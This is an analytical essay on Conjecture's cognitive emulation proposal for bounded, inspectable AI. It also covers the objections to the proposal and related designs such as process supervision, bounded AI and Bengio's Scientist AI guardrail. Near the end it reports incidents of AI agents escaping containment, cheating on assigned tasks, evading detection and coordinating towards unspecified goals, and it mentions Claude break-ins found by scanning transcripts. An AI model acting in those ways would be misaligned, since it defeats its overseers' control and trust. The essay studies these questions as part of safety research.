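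The same kind of test could also count against Christiano's view. Experience with weaker systems would lose much of its value if a remedy worked on several generations of models and then failed abruptly on the next, without warning signs in the laboratory, or if planners were found to conceal more from their supervisors as both became more capable. Christiano himself warned that laboratory tests could mislead. Because language models learn from text that people wrote, and people rate their answers, a model may behave well under human-level oversight and fail only once its abilities exceed those of its overseers. An experiment with a weakened overseer might not reveal this.

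Testing Alfour's idea of a larger system requires a different experiment. Researchers could let agents run for months with their own notes, tools and copies of themselves, then compare what the whole collection pursues at the end with its original instructions. If its aims drifted and the agents failed to notice or correct the change, the experiment would supply the mechanism that Alfour could not in 2022. Christiano's answer about the two rates would get its first direct support if the agents caught the drift themselves and did so more reliably with each new model.

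## What cognitive emulation proposes to build

In *Cognitive Emulation* (February 2023), Leahy and Alfour proposed building systems that need less aligning than a general agent, in case nobody can align one in time. They called these systems CoEms, short for cognitive emulations. A CoEm would be bounded, meaning that people could limit and predict its abilities and possible effects before using it. Leahy and Alfour thought CoEms would be far simpler to build than an aligned AGI, and a useful step towards one.

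The proposal is short, and much of its substance is in fourteen footnotes. Leahy and Alfour set five requirements for a CoEm. It should copy human thinking at the level of thoughts, not neurons, and contain as little unexplained computation as possible. Its builders should be able to predict and limit what it can do. Its abilities should stay roughly within the human range, and people should be able to redirect it about as easily as they redirect one another.

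### Chess for human reasons

Leahy and Alfour wanted AI to be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The best-known chess programs play well for other reasons. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined millions of positions a second and scored them with rules its makers had written and tuned. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and stores what it learned in the parameters of a neural network. A person looks at a handful of moves, rejects one because it loses a knight, and can explain this to a pupil.

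One reader of the proposal, a self-described OK chess player rated about 1400, remarked that AlphaZero seemed to play much as they did. Their intuition, trained on puzzles and games, suggested good moves, and they checked those moves with a shallow search. They could not explain the intuition or teach it in words. If strong human players work the same way, a faithful copy of human chess would include a large part that nobody understands.

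Leahy and Alfour had already allowed for some of this. They use "Magic" to mean computation that works without anyone knowing how, and they apply the term to much of human intuition as well as to most modern machine learning. "The same reasons" can therefore only mean the reasons that people can state and check, with something opaque filling the gaps between them. How useful a CoEm would be depends on how large those gaps are.

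### Thoughts, not neurons

In computing, an emulator makes one machine behave like another. A laptop can run games written for an old console because the emulator reproduces what the console's circuits did, even though the laptop's circuits are different. Leahy and Alfour used the word in this sense. For them, a step of reasoning could run on a neural network or ordinary code, as long as it did what the human step would do and nothing else happened unnoticed.

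This separates Conjecture's plan from whole-brain emulation, which tries to copy the brain itself. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* defines a brain emulation as a computational model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. To make one, researchers have to record the activity of neurons, map how they connect, and run the resulting model, preferably with a body. Researchers have become much better at all three since Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for the field in 2008. But no method can yet record individual spikes from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species.

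Even a complete map of a brain is not a working copy of it. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system made by the research institute HHMI Janelia, Google and others. People soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026) examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The maker of the Beat Saber video, for example, said that the system was overtrained on one music track and did not generalise to others.

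People would also have different reasons to trust emulated brains and CoEms. Trust in an emulated brain, or "em" as the economist Robin Hanson calls it, depends on how faithful the copy is. An accurate copy of a decent person should act as that person would, even though nobody can read its workings. Leahy and Alfour regarded ems as big black boxes for this reason. They wanted people to be able to trust a CoEm by looking inside it and following what it was doing.

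That makes inspection essential, because good behaviour alone is poor evidence of how a system works. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three co-authors connected the neural wiring of a nematode worm to a simulated fly's body. They trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked very realistically. They called the result biologically meaningless because it taught them nothing about either animal. A program could likewise reach a lawyer's conclusions without anything like a lawyer's reasoning, and comparing only the conclusions would not reveal this.

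### Marking the Magic

Leahy and Alfour accepted that a useful system would need some Magic. They wanted builders to use it as seldom as possible and to record where and why they used it.

They compared this record with a feature of the programming language Rust. Many serious software faults come from a program reading or writing memory that it should not touch. Rust's compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, rejects most code that could do this. A programmer who needs an operation that the compiler cannot check must put it in a block marked `unsafe`. That block can still cause a memory fault, but anyone looking for the fault knows which few lines to suspect. Leahy and Alfour wanted the same kind of label on every part of a CoEm that nobody can explain. They call unexplained behaviour outside the labelled parts a leak.

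Rust's compiler enforces the rule mechanically, so a programmer who forgets the label gets an error message. No comparable tool yet exists to certify that a piece of reasoning is free of Magic, so people would have to apply the labels by judgement. Faults in unsafe Rust code can also corrupt data that safe code relies on. Similarly, a wrong answer from a labelled neural network can pass through a series of clear steps and make the final result wrong.

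Leahy described the finished product in an interview with Spencer Greenberg on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (June 2023). If a user asks GPT-4 why it wrote a program a certain way, it gives a plausible explanation, and if asked again it may give a different one. Neither explanation may have any connection to how the model produced the code. A CoEm would supply what Leahy called a causal trace, a record of the steps that actually led to the result. A user could open any step and see the evidence and reasoning behind it.

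Leahy's argument that this was possible started from his own computer. He did not know how all of it worked, but each part could be explained by an engineer, a blueprint or a textbook. Many thousands of people in different companies had built it by passing explanations to one another in words and diagrams. The knowledge that went into it could therefore be shared in forms that carry only a little information at a time, and Leahy thought software could reproduce reasoning of that kind.

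Greenberg objected that scientists often get their ideas from hunches and only later produce an orderly account, when they defend a result to others. Leahy largely agreed. He guessed that explaining intuition cleanly might take fifty years of research, and planned to use language models for it in the meantime. This narrows the promise considerably, because the trace would show where an idea entered and how the system checked it, but often not where the idea came from. That hardly matters for a mathematical proof, which can be checked conclusively, but it matters more for a business forecast, which may have no good check until years later.

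### What Ought had already tried

Leahy and Alfour did not claim to have invented these ideas. They named Chris Olah and the research organisation Ought as forerunners and, to a lesser degree, John Wentworth, Paul Christiano and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Ought came closest in practice, having spent years on breaking reasoning into steps that people can check. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* recounts that Holden Karnofsky later discussed this approach as process-based supervision and credited it mainly to Christiano.

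Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts two ways of building a system. Developers can train it on outcomes, adjusting everything inside it until the final results score well. Or they can supervise the process, giving each part a job that makes sense by itself and judging how well it does that job. If someone asked whether to take iron supplements, a process-based system would clarify the question, search for studies, discard those with the wrong population or a high risk of bias, and summarise the rest. A person can check each step without already knowing the right answer.

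Dividing a system into parts does not by itself make it understandable. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero has one network that represents the position, another that predicts how it will change and a third that suggests moves. DeepMind trained all three together to win games, so none of them has to represent anything a person would recognise, even though the second looks like a model of the world. Ought warned that the same could happen to any readable system, because its components gradually stop matching their labels once developers tune them all for a better final score. Ought also admitted that such tuning nearly always improves the score, and that end-to-end systems had replaced more structured ones in vision and language.

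Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) described doing this work by hand in *Iterated Decomposition*. They were building Elicit, Ought's research assistant, which had to identify the placebo used in a study from a medical paper, among other tasks. They first split this task into finding the relevant passage and reading the answer from it. Then they ran the program on papers for which they knew the answers. When it was wrong, they used ICE, a viewer that records the input and output of every step, to check whether the program had picked the wrong passage or misread the right one. They fixed that step or split it further, and ran the program again.

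| Task | Accuracy of the less divided version | Accuracy after refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo in a medical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Judge whether participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

Reppert and colleagues measured these gains on papers they had held back from development, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the examples. The results show that decomposition can make a system more accurate as well as easier to read, at least with the models of early 2023. But the final versions still got about a third of the answers wrong, and the developers had correct answers to compare against, which nobody has in original alignment research.

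Conjecture went further than Ought in wanting a ceiling on ability. *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*, published in July 2023, lists four things the company would avoid: scaling models without limit, autonomous agents or swarms of them, big black boxes, and training a whole system end to end to act. A person would stay in the loop while a larger system built a small module for each task. Conjecture said it knew of no other AI architecture that both limits a system's abilities and makes it reason in ways people can understand. Ought had already published working examples of understandable steps. Conjecture's addition was the ceiling, and the company disclosed much less about how to build that.

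### One contract, reviewed twice

Suppose a small company is deciding whether to sign a forty-clause contract with a supplier. An employee gives the whole contract to a large language model and asks about the risks. The model answers that the contract is mostly standard, but that clause 14 limits the supplier's liability to £50,000, which seems low. This advice may be excellent, but the whole process that produced it is Magic. If the answer doesn't mention clause 31, the employee can't tell from it whether the model missed the clause, misunderstood it or judged it harmless. The employee can ask for an explanation, but that would be more text from the same model.

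A system built the way Leahy and Alfour wanted would divide up the work.

| Step | What does it | What the trace contains | Where Magic remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the contract into clauses | Ordinary code | Forty numbered clauses | None |
| Sort the clauses by subject | Small language model | "Clause 14: liability" | In the sorting |
| Extract the terms | Language model | £50,000, with the exact words it came from | In the reading, though code confirms that the words are in the clause |
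| Compare the terms with company policy | Ordinary code | Policy requires £200,000; the clause fails | None |
| Interpret vague wording, such as "reasonable efforts" | Language model, then a lawyer | Two possible readings and the lawyer's choice | Most of the model's part, and some of the lawyer's |
| Decide whether to sign | A manager | The decision and the reasons given | In the manager's judgement |

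When this system makes a mistake, the employee can find the step that caused it, correct that step and rerun the review. If the system wrongly approved the £50,000 limit, for example, the trace shows whether it filed clause 14 under the wrong subject, read the figure as £500,000 or applied an outdated policy. The system also has no step that sends emails or signs documents, so it can't do either, whatever the language models output.

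Errors still accumulate across steps. If the sorting, extraction and interpretation steps each handle 97% of clauses correctly, and their mistakes are independent, all three will be right for about 91% of clauses (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97). That leaves three or four mishandled clauses in a forty-clause contract. The lawyer has to catch them, and the trace helps only if the lawyer reads it.

A harder problem arises when every step is right but the conclusion is wrong. Clause 31 might state that the limit in clause 14 does not apply to data breaches. A program that reads one clause at a time would record both correctly and miss the connection. Reppert and colleagues cite an experiment by Press and others in which language models that answered every part of a question correctly still got the whole question wrong about 40% of the time. Developers can add a step that looks for cross-references, and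 another for definitions that change the meaning of later clauses. Each addition makes the system more thorough but also longer and harder to oversee, and developers have to anticipate a type of connection before they can add a step for it.

The labels in the last column also do not show how much Magic is inside each box. The model that interprets "reasonable efforts" may be the same large model that advised the employee in the first version, with all its other abilities. The surrounding steps restrict what it receives and what happens to its answer, but they do not make the model itself more limited or easier to understand.

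### Within the human range

Leahy and Alfour wanted builders to know a system's abilities before switching it on. People had discovered many of GPT-3's abilities only long after its release, and builders would have no warning if a system became dangerous in the same way. Builders who understand each part and how the parts combine should be able to work out beforehand what the whole system can do.

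Three readers raised a difficulty with this in March 2023, in *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*. Neuroscientists who completely understood a two-year-old's brain could tell what the child was able to do now, but not necessarily what the same brain could do at thirty. A CoEm that keeps learning presents the same problem, so its builders would have to stop it from learning after inspecting it, or inspect it again whenever it changed.

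The human range matters because people have long experience of keeping other people in check. Laws, audits and company rules are all designed for roughly human abilities. Leahy and Alfour turned this into a test of whether CoEms could replace the people in any scheme without breaking it or drastically changing how it behaves. They called it a good way to tell whether someone was building CoEms or "just slightly fancier unaligned AGI".

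Many companies, for instance, have one clerk prepare a payment and another approve it. The rule works because two people seldom make the same mistake, and because conspiring is risky for both. If the company replaced both clerks with copies of one language model, the copies could easily make the same mistake, and the second check would add little. The written procedure would be the same, but the arrangement would fail the test. The test is demanding because it applies to the whole arrangement, not only to how well each system does its job.

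Speed makes "human range" hard to define. A reader asked whether a system that writes long texts in seconds, day and night, is still within that range. Leahy told Greenberg that "no smarter than a human" was probably a bad way to put it, and that he meant a system that solves problems the way humans do, though it could outwork them because it did not sleep. He wanted it to give one person the equivalent of a thousand human-level workers, without making that person a thousand times cleverer. If the mathematician John von Neumann could not have invented some technology, a CoEm should not be able to either.

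But earlier in the same interview, Leahy said that a thousand von Neumanns without a conscience would probably be enough to destroy the world, or at least to start a third world war. Limiting the kind of reasoning a CoEm can do therefore cannot make it safe when a user can run many at once. Leahy also relied on a CoEm not being an agent. It would have no personality or emotions, and a person would supply all its aims.

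That property belongs to the last of the five requirements. Leahy and Alfour observed that people are easy to redirect, up to a point. Workers do many different jobs for pay, and speedrunners, who race to finish video games, put enormous effort into lowering an arbitrary number. Leahy and Alfour expected to reproduce this flexibility while leaving out most human emotions, values and desires. The three readers asked what kind of redirection they meant. An employer can change what a worker has reason to do, but changing what the worker fundamentally wants is much harder, especially when the two are equally powerful.

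This requirement is also in tension with the swap test. In a footnote, Leahy and Alfour include emotional, cultural and self-preserving limits among those that laws take for granted. Fear of prison or loyalty to colleagues may keep a clerk from stealing. A system without emotions has neither reason to refuse, and will help with the theft if the person directing it asks. Removing human motives eliminates ambition and greed, but also some of the motives that have made human institutions work. Restraint then has to come from the user or from rules built into the system.

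### The intended route to safety

Leahy and Alfour wanted researchers to supervise CoEms and use them to work much faster on alignment and on the hard questions of knowledge and method behind it. The resulting theory would apply to superintelligence, and the most dangerous period would end before anyone deployed the first AGI. Christiano had also wanted AI systems to do much of the alignment work, but in their 2022 debate Alfour had doubted that anyone could get this work from such systems before they became dangerous. The CoEm plan would avoid this problem by giving the work to systems that could not become dangerous unexpectedly.

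Leahy told Greenberg that a CoEm was not a solution to alignment and that he did not know where to start on one. In his example, if a user asked an aligned system to shoot them in the foot, it would refuse and bring them flowers, whereas a CoEm would take off the whole leg. Conjecture described the benefit as moving from the risk of misalignment to the risk of misuse. Misuse is a more familiar problem, and governments have some practice with it, but the potential harm grows with the power of the tool.

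Users could also break the bounds by accident. In 2023 hobbyists were using the program AutoGPT to turn GPT-4 into an agent. Leahy warned that if someone did the same with a CoEm and told it to build nanotechnology, the guarantees would no longer hold. He imagined a 200-page manual of things not to do, and the kind of security used for state secrets, because anyone who stole the system could remove its limits, which would often make it stronger.

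Leahy had gone further in April, in Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (2023). *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* quotes him as expecting that one could make a CoEm superhuman simply by "changing variables", after which the safety argument would no longer hold. A builder who understands a system well enough to cap its abilities probably also knows how to raise the cap, so the limit depends on the people who control the system. Leahy and Alfour had conceded as much in their last footnote, where they corrected "limit" to "allow the user to limit".

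Leahy also told the Future of Life Institute that he would use a working CoEm to produce a great deal of economic value and offer people whatever they wanted in return for not building AGI. He would work closely with governments and intelligence services to keep it secure. The response's author objected that outsiders could not tell a secret CoEm from any other secret AI and would have to take its safety on trust. The objection is fair, because a readable trace reassures only the people who are allowed to read it. Leahy could let independent inspectors in, but each one who learned how the system worked would increase the risk of a leak.

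Leahy and Alfour also admitted at the outset that their way to AGI was slower. They compared it to Deep Blue, which had needed a great deal of special human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero. Whether anyone would wait for the slower method depends on competition and politics as much as on design. They also acknowledged withholding most technical details because, they said, other companies were racing to build systems as powerful and general as possible.

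As a result, readers could judge the aims but hardly the method. The three readers of March 2023 asked for the building blocks, an example experiment and an explanation of how Conjecture meant to reduce Magic, which they thought was central to the plan. Someone from Conjecture thanked them and promised a follow-up post within a couple of weeks. A later commenter on the same page asked whether the company still planned to answer.

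### The 2024 roadmap

Conjecture published a fuller account, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, on 2 December 2024. In it, Leahy and Alfour (2024) now presented the problem as one of software engineering. They used "cognitive software" to mean instructions that a manager could write on a sheet of paper for an intern, but that programmers cannot yet turn into ordinary code. They thought developers should build and maintain such programs as carefully as any other important software.

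Leahy and Alfour's example of how not to build software was the Oracle database. According to a former employee's story, the program has millions of lines of code that nobody fully understands. Whenever programmers change a line, they have to run millions of tests and then adjust obscure settings until the failures go away. They considered AI development worse, because Oracle's engineers can at least test small pieces of their code separately. In most engineering, a team that understands too little soon becomes unable to improve its product, but more data and computing power can give a neural network new abilities without anyone understanding it better.

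They posted the same text on LessWrong as *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*. It sets out five phases, which they expected to overlap.

| Phase | Aim | State in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure | Let developers write and run AI programs without managing servers and databases | Tactics, open for early testing |
| 2. Programming language | Build the use of language models into the language itself | CTAC, an early version available through Tactics |
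| 3. Horizontal scaling | Combine many simple programs and keep the whole manageable | Several debugging tools in use at Conjecture, not ready for release |
| 4. Vertical scaling | Teach a model harder skills and check what it learns at each step | Internal research |
| 5. Cognitive emulation | Write programs that reason as people do | Some work done, with few details given |

Tactics was an online platform where programmers could use a single line of code to prompt a language model for, say, a random furry mammal and store the answer. The platform gave the program a web address through which other software could use it. CTAC, short for Cognitive Tactics, was inspired by Ltac, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Ltac's `try` command attempts a step and, if the step fails, restores the whole proof to its earlier state. Leahy and Alfour wanted similar commands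 for AI programs. One might pause a program and wait for a person when its recent steps look wrong, and another might turn a successful series of steps into a reusable program.

Their model for the third phase was Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing short programs. Voyager saves the programs that work and uses them in later ones, so it gains new skills as readable code, without changes to the network's parameters. People can check such a system by reading a program before it runs, watching and pausing it while it runs, or studying the trace afterwards. But Voyager's collection soon became untidy. The first programs were for sensible skills like making a chest or mining coal, but later ones included oddities such as a second version of a program for mining exactly five pieces of coal. Thousands of short, readable programs can be as hard to oversee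 as Oracle's database, and Leahy and Alfour acknowledged that keeping them in order was the main problem of this phase.

The fourth phase addressed the language models themselves. Leahy and Alfour imagined an "Empty Language Model", which would first learn the patterns of language and reasoning without facts about the world. Developers would then add facts one at a time, see what the model concluded from each, and undo any addition with unwanted effects. The model in the contract example could then learn commercial law without also learning how to manipulate people. Leahy and Alfour called the idea speculative and said building a true version was too expensive for them. Their researchers were instead working on predicting what an existing model would learn from a small amount of extra training.

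The tools Conjecture released therefore fell short of the system it had proposed in 2023. Tactics and CTAC could help a developer see where a program called a language model and what the model returned, which served the aim of keeping track of Magic. But the models were ordinary large ones from other companies, and neither tool limited what they could do or explained how they reached an answer. Limiting and explaining the models depended on the fourth phase, which Conjecture had not finished and could only partly afford.

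Leahy and Alfour illustrated cognitive emulation itself with an example from mathematics. Mathematicians know many tricks for finding proofs, and pass most of them on in conversation. Leahy and Alfour thought that software that captured such intuitions well enough to reuse them widely would be a major milestone. They wrote that they had much more to say about what human thinking is and how to reproduce it, but left that for later.

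Conjecture followed the roadmap with tutorials, showing users on 5 December how to use Tactics to make a copy of the web game Infinite Craft, and on 13 December how to write a simple text game. On LessWrong, one commenter who had valued the company's focus on extinction complained that the roadmap had "lost the plot" and read like a rant against AI-generated art. Much of its first half does deal with poor online content and social media, but Leahy and Alfour had not dropped their concern about extinction. Their plan assumed that humanity would choose not to go straight to superintelligence, and they referred readers to a separate document, *A Narrow Path*, for the policies this would require.

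## Whether bounded AI can be built and can compete

Readers raised most of the serious objections to *Cognitive Emulation* in its comments. Some doubted that Leahy and Alfour could build a CoEm. Others thought it would come too late, or that few people would choose it over a stronger system nobody understood.

### A list of properties without a method

One reader said the post set out requirements for safe AI but left out the "how". Another wrote that it "sounds like a wish to me, not like a research agenda", and argued that not much of the alignment problem would remain if anyone knew how to build human-like systems without Magic.

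A more sympathetic reader guessed that Conjecture might use interpretability to find a subsystem inside a language model, work out what it does, and repeat this until little Magic was left. But the one such result the reader had studied closely gave a clear match only for single-layer networks fitting straight lines to data, which are far simpler than GPT-4.

The best reply is that Conjecture could start without explaining language models. Developers can split a task into steps and repair the ones that fail, as Ought had already done with measurable gains, and Conjecture's programming tools were meant to make this easier. This method applies to the structure around a language model, but *Cognitive Emulation* offered nothing comparable for the model itself. The later roadmap, *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, proposed teaching a model one fact at a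 time, and Leahy and Alfour wrote that they "think we know how to get all the way". They described no experiment that would let a reader judge this claim, and they called the research highly speculative in the same passage. The objection therefore still holds for the model, which contains most of the system's Magic.

### Hand-built reasoning has lost before

Another reader thought a CoEm would be harder to build than AGI because it resembled the AI of earlier decades, which "didn't work at all until they decided to switch to Magic". That is too harsh, since some early systems did useful work. In the 1980s companies built expert systems, programs with hundreds or thousands of if-then rules that engineers had worked out by interviewing specialists. But these were expensive to maintain, because a new rule could conflict with old ones, and they failed on cases that no rule covered. Neural networks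 trained on examples later did far better at image recognition, speech recognition and translation.

Unlike the builders of expert systems, programmers using Leahy and Alfour's approach would not have to write common sense down as rules, because any step that needed it could call a language model. Leahy and Alfour also pointed to human designs that have lasted, such as the relational model, a 1969 theory about storing data in tables that still underlies almost every widely used database. But the relational model organises facts that people supply, and judgement has been much harder to write down.

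Chess, their own example, shows how a hand-built system can stay competitive by using a neural network to evaluate positions. The program Stockfish used to score positions with rules its developers had written. In 2020 they added a small neural network to do this, and by 2024 they had removed the last of the hand-written scoring rules. People still write the code that searches through possible moves, and Stockfish has remained one of the strongest chess programs in the world. Explicit structure can therefore compete, at least when it contains good Magic. But Stockfish searches millions of positions a second and plays far better than any person, so it is neither human-like nor limited to the human range.

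### Human skill is opaque too

The chess player who saw their own game in AlphaZero thought human intelligence in general looked like "a load of opaque neural nets combined with a rudimentary search function". If that is right, a faithful emulation of human thought would consist mostly of Magic, and a readable one would lack most of a human's skill.

A reader with a background in neuroscience replied that even an opaque emulation would be easier to control than a person, because engineers could read and edit every connection, wipe the system's memory, and run it through the same situation thousands of times with small changes. This is true, but the developers of GPT-4 could do all of this with their model and still could not predict what it would do.

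A better reply is that people can sometimes limit a system without understanding it. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Its neural network is largely opaque, but its output is always a shape. *Bounded AI might be viable* (Mateusz, March 2025) names AlphaFold as a working example of bounded AI. Conjecture's July 2023 introduction similarly recommended training language models for "specific, predictable tasks".

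Bounding a model is much harder in language than in biology. A model that reads contracts has to interpret terms such as "flood", "bankruptcy" and "reasonable person", and training it to do this also gives it a great deal of other knowledge. Its output is text, which can contain instructions, computer code or attempts to persuade. Restricting the type of output therefore constrains AlphaFold far more than it constrains a model that reads contracts.

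### Readable parts and unreadable wholes

One reader compared the proposal with Eric Drexler's Open Agency Model, which also divides an AI system's work among separate components. They argued that having many parts does not by itself make a system easier to interpret or redirect, and that builders have to show that a particular design has these advantages over a particular alternative. Mateusz makes a related distinction between a model and the joint system around it. Extra software can give a model abilities it lacks on its own, and monitoring can take some away, so measuring each part separately does not establish what the whole system can do.

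Alfour's warning to Christiano about drift in the notes, tools and programs around a network also applies to a CoEm, because it too is a larger system built around a network. He could answer that a CoEm's builders would write or inspect the surrounding programs, whereas an agent accumulates its notes and tools as it works.

That answer works only if people can keep up with the programs. Leahy and Alfour wanted to revive measures such as cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent routes through a program. A program with ten yes-or-no branches scores eleven, and a tool could automatically reject any program that exceeded a limit. But a call to a language model adds nothing to the score, however complicated the processing inside the model, so the measure would help people manage the code without helping them understand the labelled Magic.

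Errors accumulated over three steps in the contract review, and longer chains fail much more often. Suppose a task needs fifty steps in sequence and each step independently succeeds 99% of the time. The probability that all fifty succeed is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61%. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, it rises to 0.999<sup>50</sup>, or about 95%.

The second figure also shows the value of checking, because a step that is 99% reliable becomes 99.9% reliable if a check catches nine out of ten errors and someone corrects them. A readable trace makes such checks easier to add, which favours Conjecture's approach. But general agents also work in long sequences, and they can notice a failed test and try an approach that no one planned. A fixed workflow recovers only where its builders expected trouble, so a general agent can finish more tasks even if it makes more mistakes.

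### A thousand fast workers

Copying a human-level system raises a different problem. One reader observed that running one human-level mind at human speed achieves about as much as hiring someone, but running a thousand at a thousand times human speed creates a completely different system, which someone would still have to align.

Even a thousand copies working at fifty times human speed would do at most 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 person-years of work in one year. They would reach that limit only if they never waited for one another, for an experiment or for a person.

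Leahy's limit, that a CoEm should invent nothing a brilliant person could not, does not settle this, because no one knows what a brilliant person could invent. Another reader pointed out that people were bad at arithmetic until they invented positional numerals, in which a digit's value depends on its place, and then became surprisingly good at it with the same brains. A large, fast workforce of CoEms could find many such methods. Each step might look like human reasoning, yet the results could go well beyond anything people have experience controlling.

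One commenter thought that copies with roughly human values might want to escape but probably would not want to kill everyone. Leahy and Alfour could not rely on this because they planned to leave out most human values.

They could rely on human review, but that would limit how much work the system could do. Suppose a hundred people can each check work ten times as fast as a person could produce it. In a year they can check 1,000 person-years of work, 2% of what the thousand fast copies produce. A careful user could run fewer copies, more slowly, and read everything. But Leahy and Alfour wanted CoEms to speed up alignment research enormously, which requires much more work than people can read.

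### Whether anyone would choose it

When asked why the project might not compete, readers mostly talked about time. One reader who liked the approach expected it to take ten to fifteen years, but expected mainstream AI to become catastrophically dangerous within about five. This reader guessed that finishing in two or three years would take hundreds or thousands of people and hundreds of millions of dollars or more, while Conjecture had a handful of people and perhaps a few million dollars. These figures apply only loosely to a CoEm because the reader was partly thinking of brain-inspired AI.

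Another commenter replied by citing the Human Genome Project. A competitor started nearly seven years into that project, used a different technology, and finished at about the same time. The comparison does not help Conjecture much, because the competitor caught up by using a faster method, and Leahy and Alfour had described their own method as slower.

Conjecture had a better case on economic grounds. In its roadmap, it argued that the economy already consists largely of human-level thinking, which institutions know how to audit. A bank that has to explain why it refused a loan may well prefer a weaker system that keeps a usable record of how it reached the decision. On this view, a CoEm only has to be good enough for jobs in which people need reasons for decisions.

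This would give Conjecture customers, but it would not stop others from building general agents. Holden Karnofsky proposed "Tool AI" in 2012, meaning AI that calculates and recommends while a person decides what to do. Mateusz lists external incentives among the main problems with it, because an agent that acts on its own is often more useful and its owners have a reason to bend the rules. For this reason, developers have already turned language models into agents. A CoEm would face the same pressure unless a ban restricted its users and rivals.

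### What 2025 and 2026 added

The competitive objection has become stronger since the proposal. The coding agents that arrived in 2025 can do hours of programming work, and their developers built them around large general models, without copying human reasoning step by step or listing what the models could do. Programming suits this approach because an agent can run its code and see at once whether it works. There is less evidence about jobs in which mistakes take years to appear, where readable reasoning would be most useful.

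The reasons for wanting an alternative have also become stronger. In September 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that in recent incidents agents had escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated towards goals no one had specified. Leahy and Alfour had wanted to avoid systems that could do such things unexpectedly.

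Structured workflows are still used, usually with a general model inside them. When Anthropic searched for break-ins by Claude, a simple scan picked out the transcripts that Claude then reviewed. Coding agents also use ordinary software to run their commands. This resembles the outer part of Conjecture's design, in which code does what it can and a language model does the rest. But Anthropic used the structure to make a huge search manageable, and it did not limit what Claude could do. Developers also kept making the models inside such workflows stronger, which a CoEm's builders would have had to stop doing.

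Mateusz, who wrote at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, tried to describe a limit on ability by imagining a space with one dimension for each ability. Below one boundary in this space, a system cannot cause a catastrophe, and above another it can deliver most of the benefits people hope to get from superintelligence. Between the two there might be a "Goldilocks Zone" of systems that are useful and safe. For example, an assistant for drug research would need to understand chemistry and design experiments, but its builders would try to keep it ignorant of human psychology and of how to copy itself to another computer.

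Mateusz's evidence that such uneven systems are possible came partly from the weaknesses of AI models in early 2025. OpenAI's o1 could answer PhD-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses perfectly, even after someone explained how. But weaknesses that nobody designed into a model may disappear within a year, and the general models of late 2026 are much stronger than the ones Mateusz described. Specialised systems like AlphaFold are better evidence, because their limits come from their design.

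Useful abilities also look difficult to separate from dangerous ones in the fields where AI is most useful. Mateusz wanted a programming agent that could write software but could not deliberately insert a security hole. But a programmer who can find and close such holes generally knows how to make them. Mateusz acknowledges that this problem arises in many fields, and rules out automating alignment research as a whole because people understand it too poorly to set safe limits. Leahy and Alfour wanted CoEms for this work. Mateusz would let bounded systems do only the parts that people can reliably check.

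Another design, Guaranteed Safe AI, which is one of the related ideas Mateusz reviews, limits a system's effects. It combines a mathematical model of the world with a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and requires a proof that the system will stay within them. The proof is useful only if the world model is accurate enough. Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), argues more broadly that AI kept below AGI can provide nearly all the benefits people want. If so, people would give up little by accepting a limit on AI's abilities, but that depends on how useful the bounded systems turn out to be.

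### Bengio's Scientist AI

The most similar project is Scientist AI, a system designed to predict without acting. Bengio and twelve co-authors proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) for use in research and as a guardrail on other companies' agents. Bengio founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the central component, a neural network called the Predictor, which estimates the probability of a statement *y* given a context *x*. Training pushes this estimate, *Q(y | x)*, towards *P<sub>n</sub>(y | x)*, the probability that a perfect reasoner would reach by starting from fixed prior beliefs and updating them on the dataset. Computing that probability exactly would take far too much computation, so the network only approximates it.

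Before training, another program has to rewrite the data to separate claims from facts. If a website calls a medicine safe, the dataset records that the website said so on a certain date. It records as facts only things such as direct measurements, completed computations and proofs. Given a swindler's letter, the Predictor should treat it as something that happened and estimate what the swindler believed and wanted, whereas an ordinary language model would continue the letter.

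Training also never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. A system trained on users' approval can learn to flatter them, because flattery changes what they do next, but the Predictor's training contains no such signal. If the whole system needs to search or use tools, separate code that people can inspect does this.

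A guardrail withholds an answer if giving it, rather than staying silent, would raise the predicted log-odds of a specified harm by more than a threshold α. The log-odds are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the predicted probability of the harm. LawZero wants to apply the same kind of check to the actions of agents such as Claude.

Bengio and colleagues then prove that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To get past the guardrail, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm across many questions in a coordinated way. They argue that very few possible Predictors do this, and that training does not directly favor those few. The proof depends on these assumptions, especially the one that dangerous Predictors are rare among the networks training could produce.

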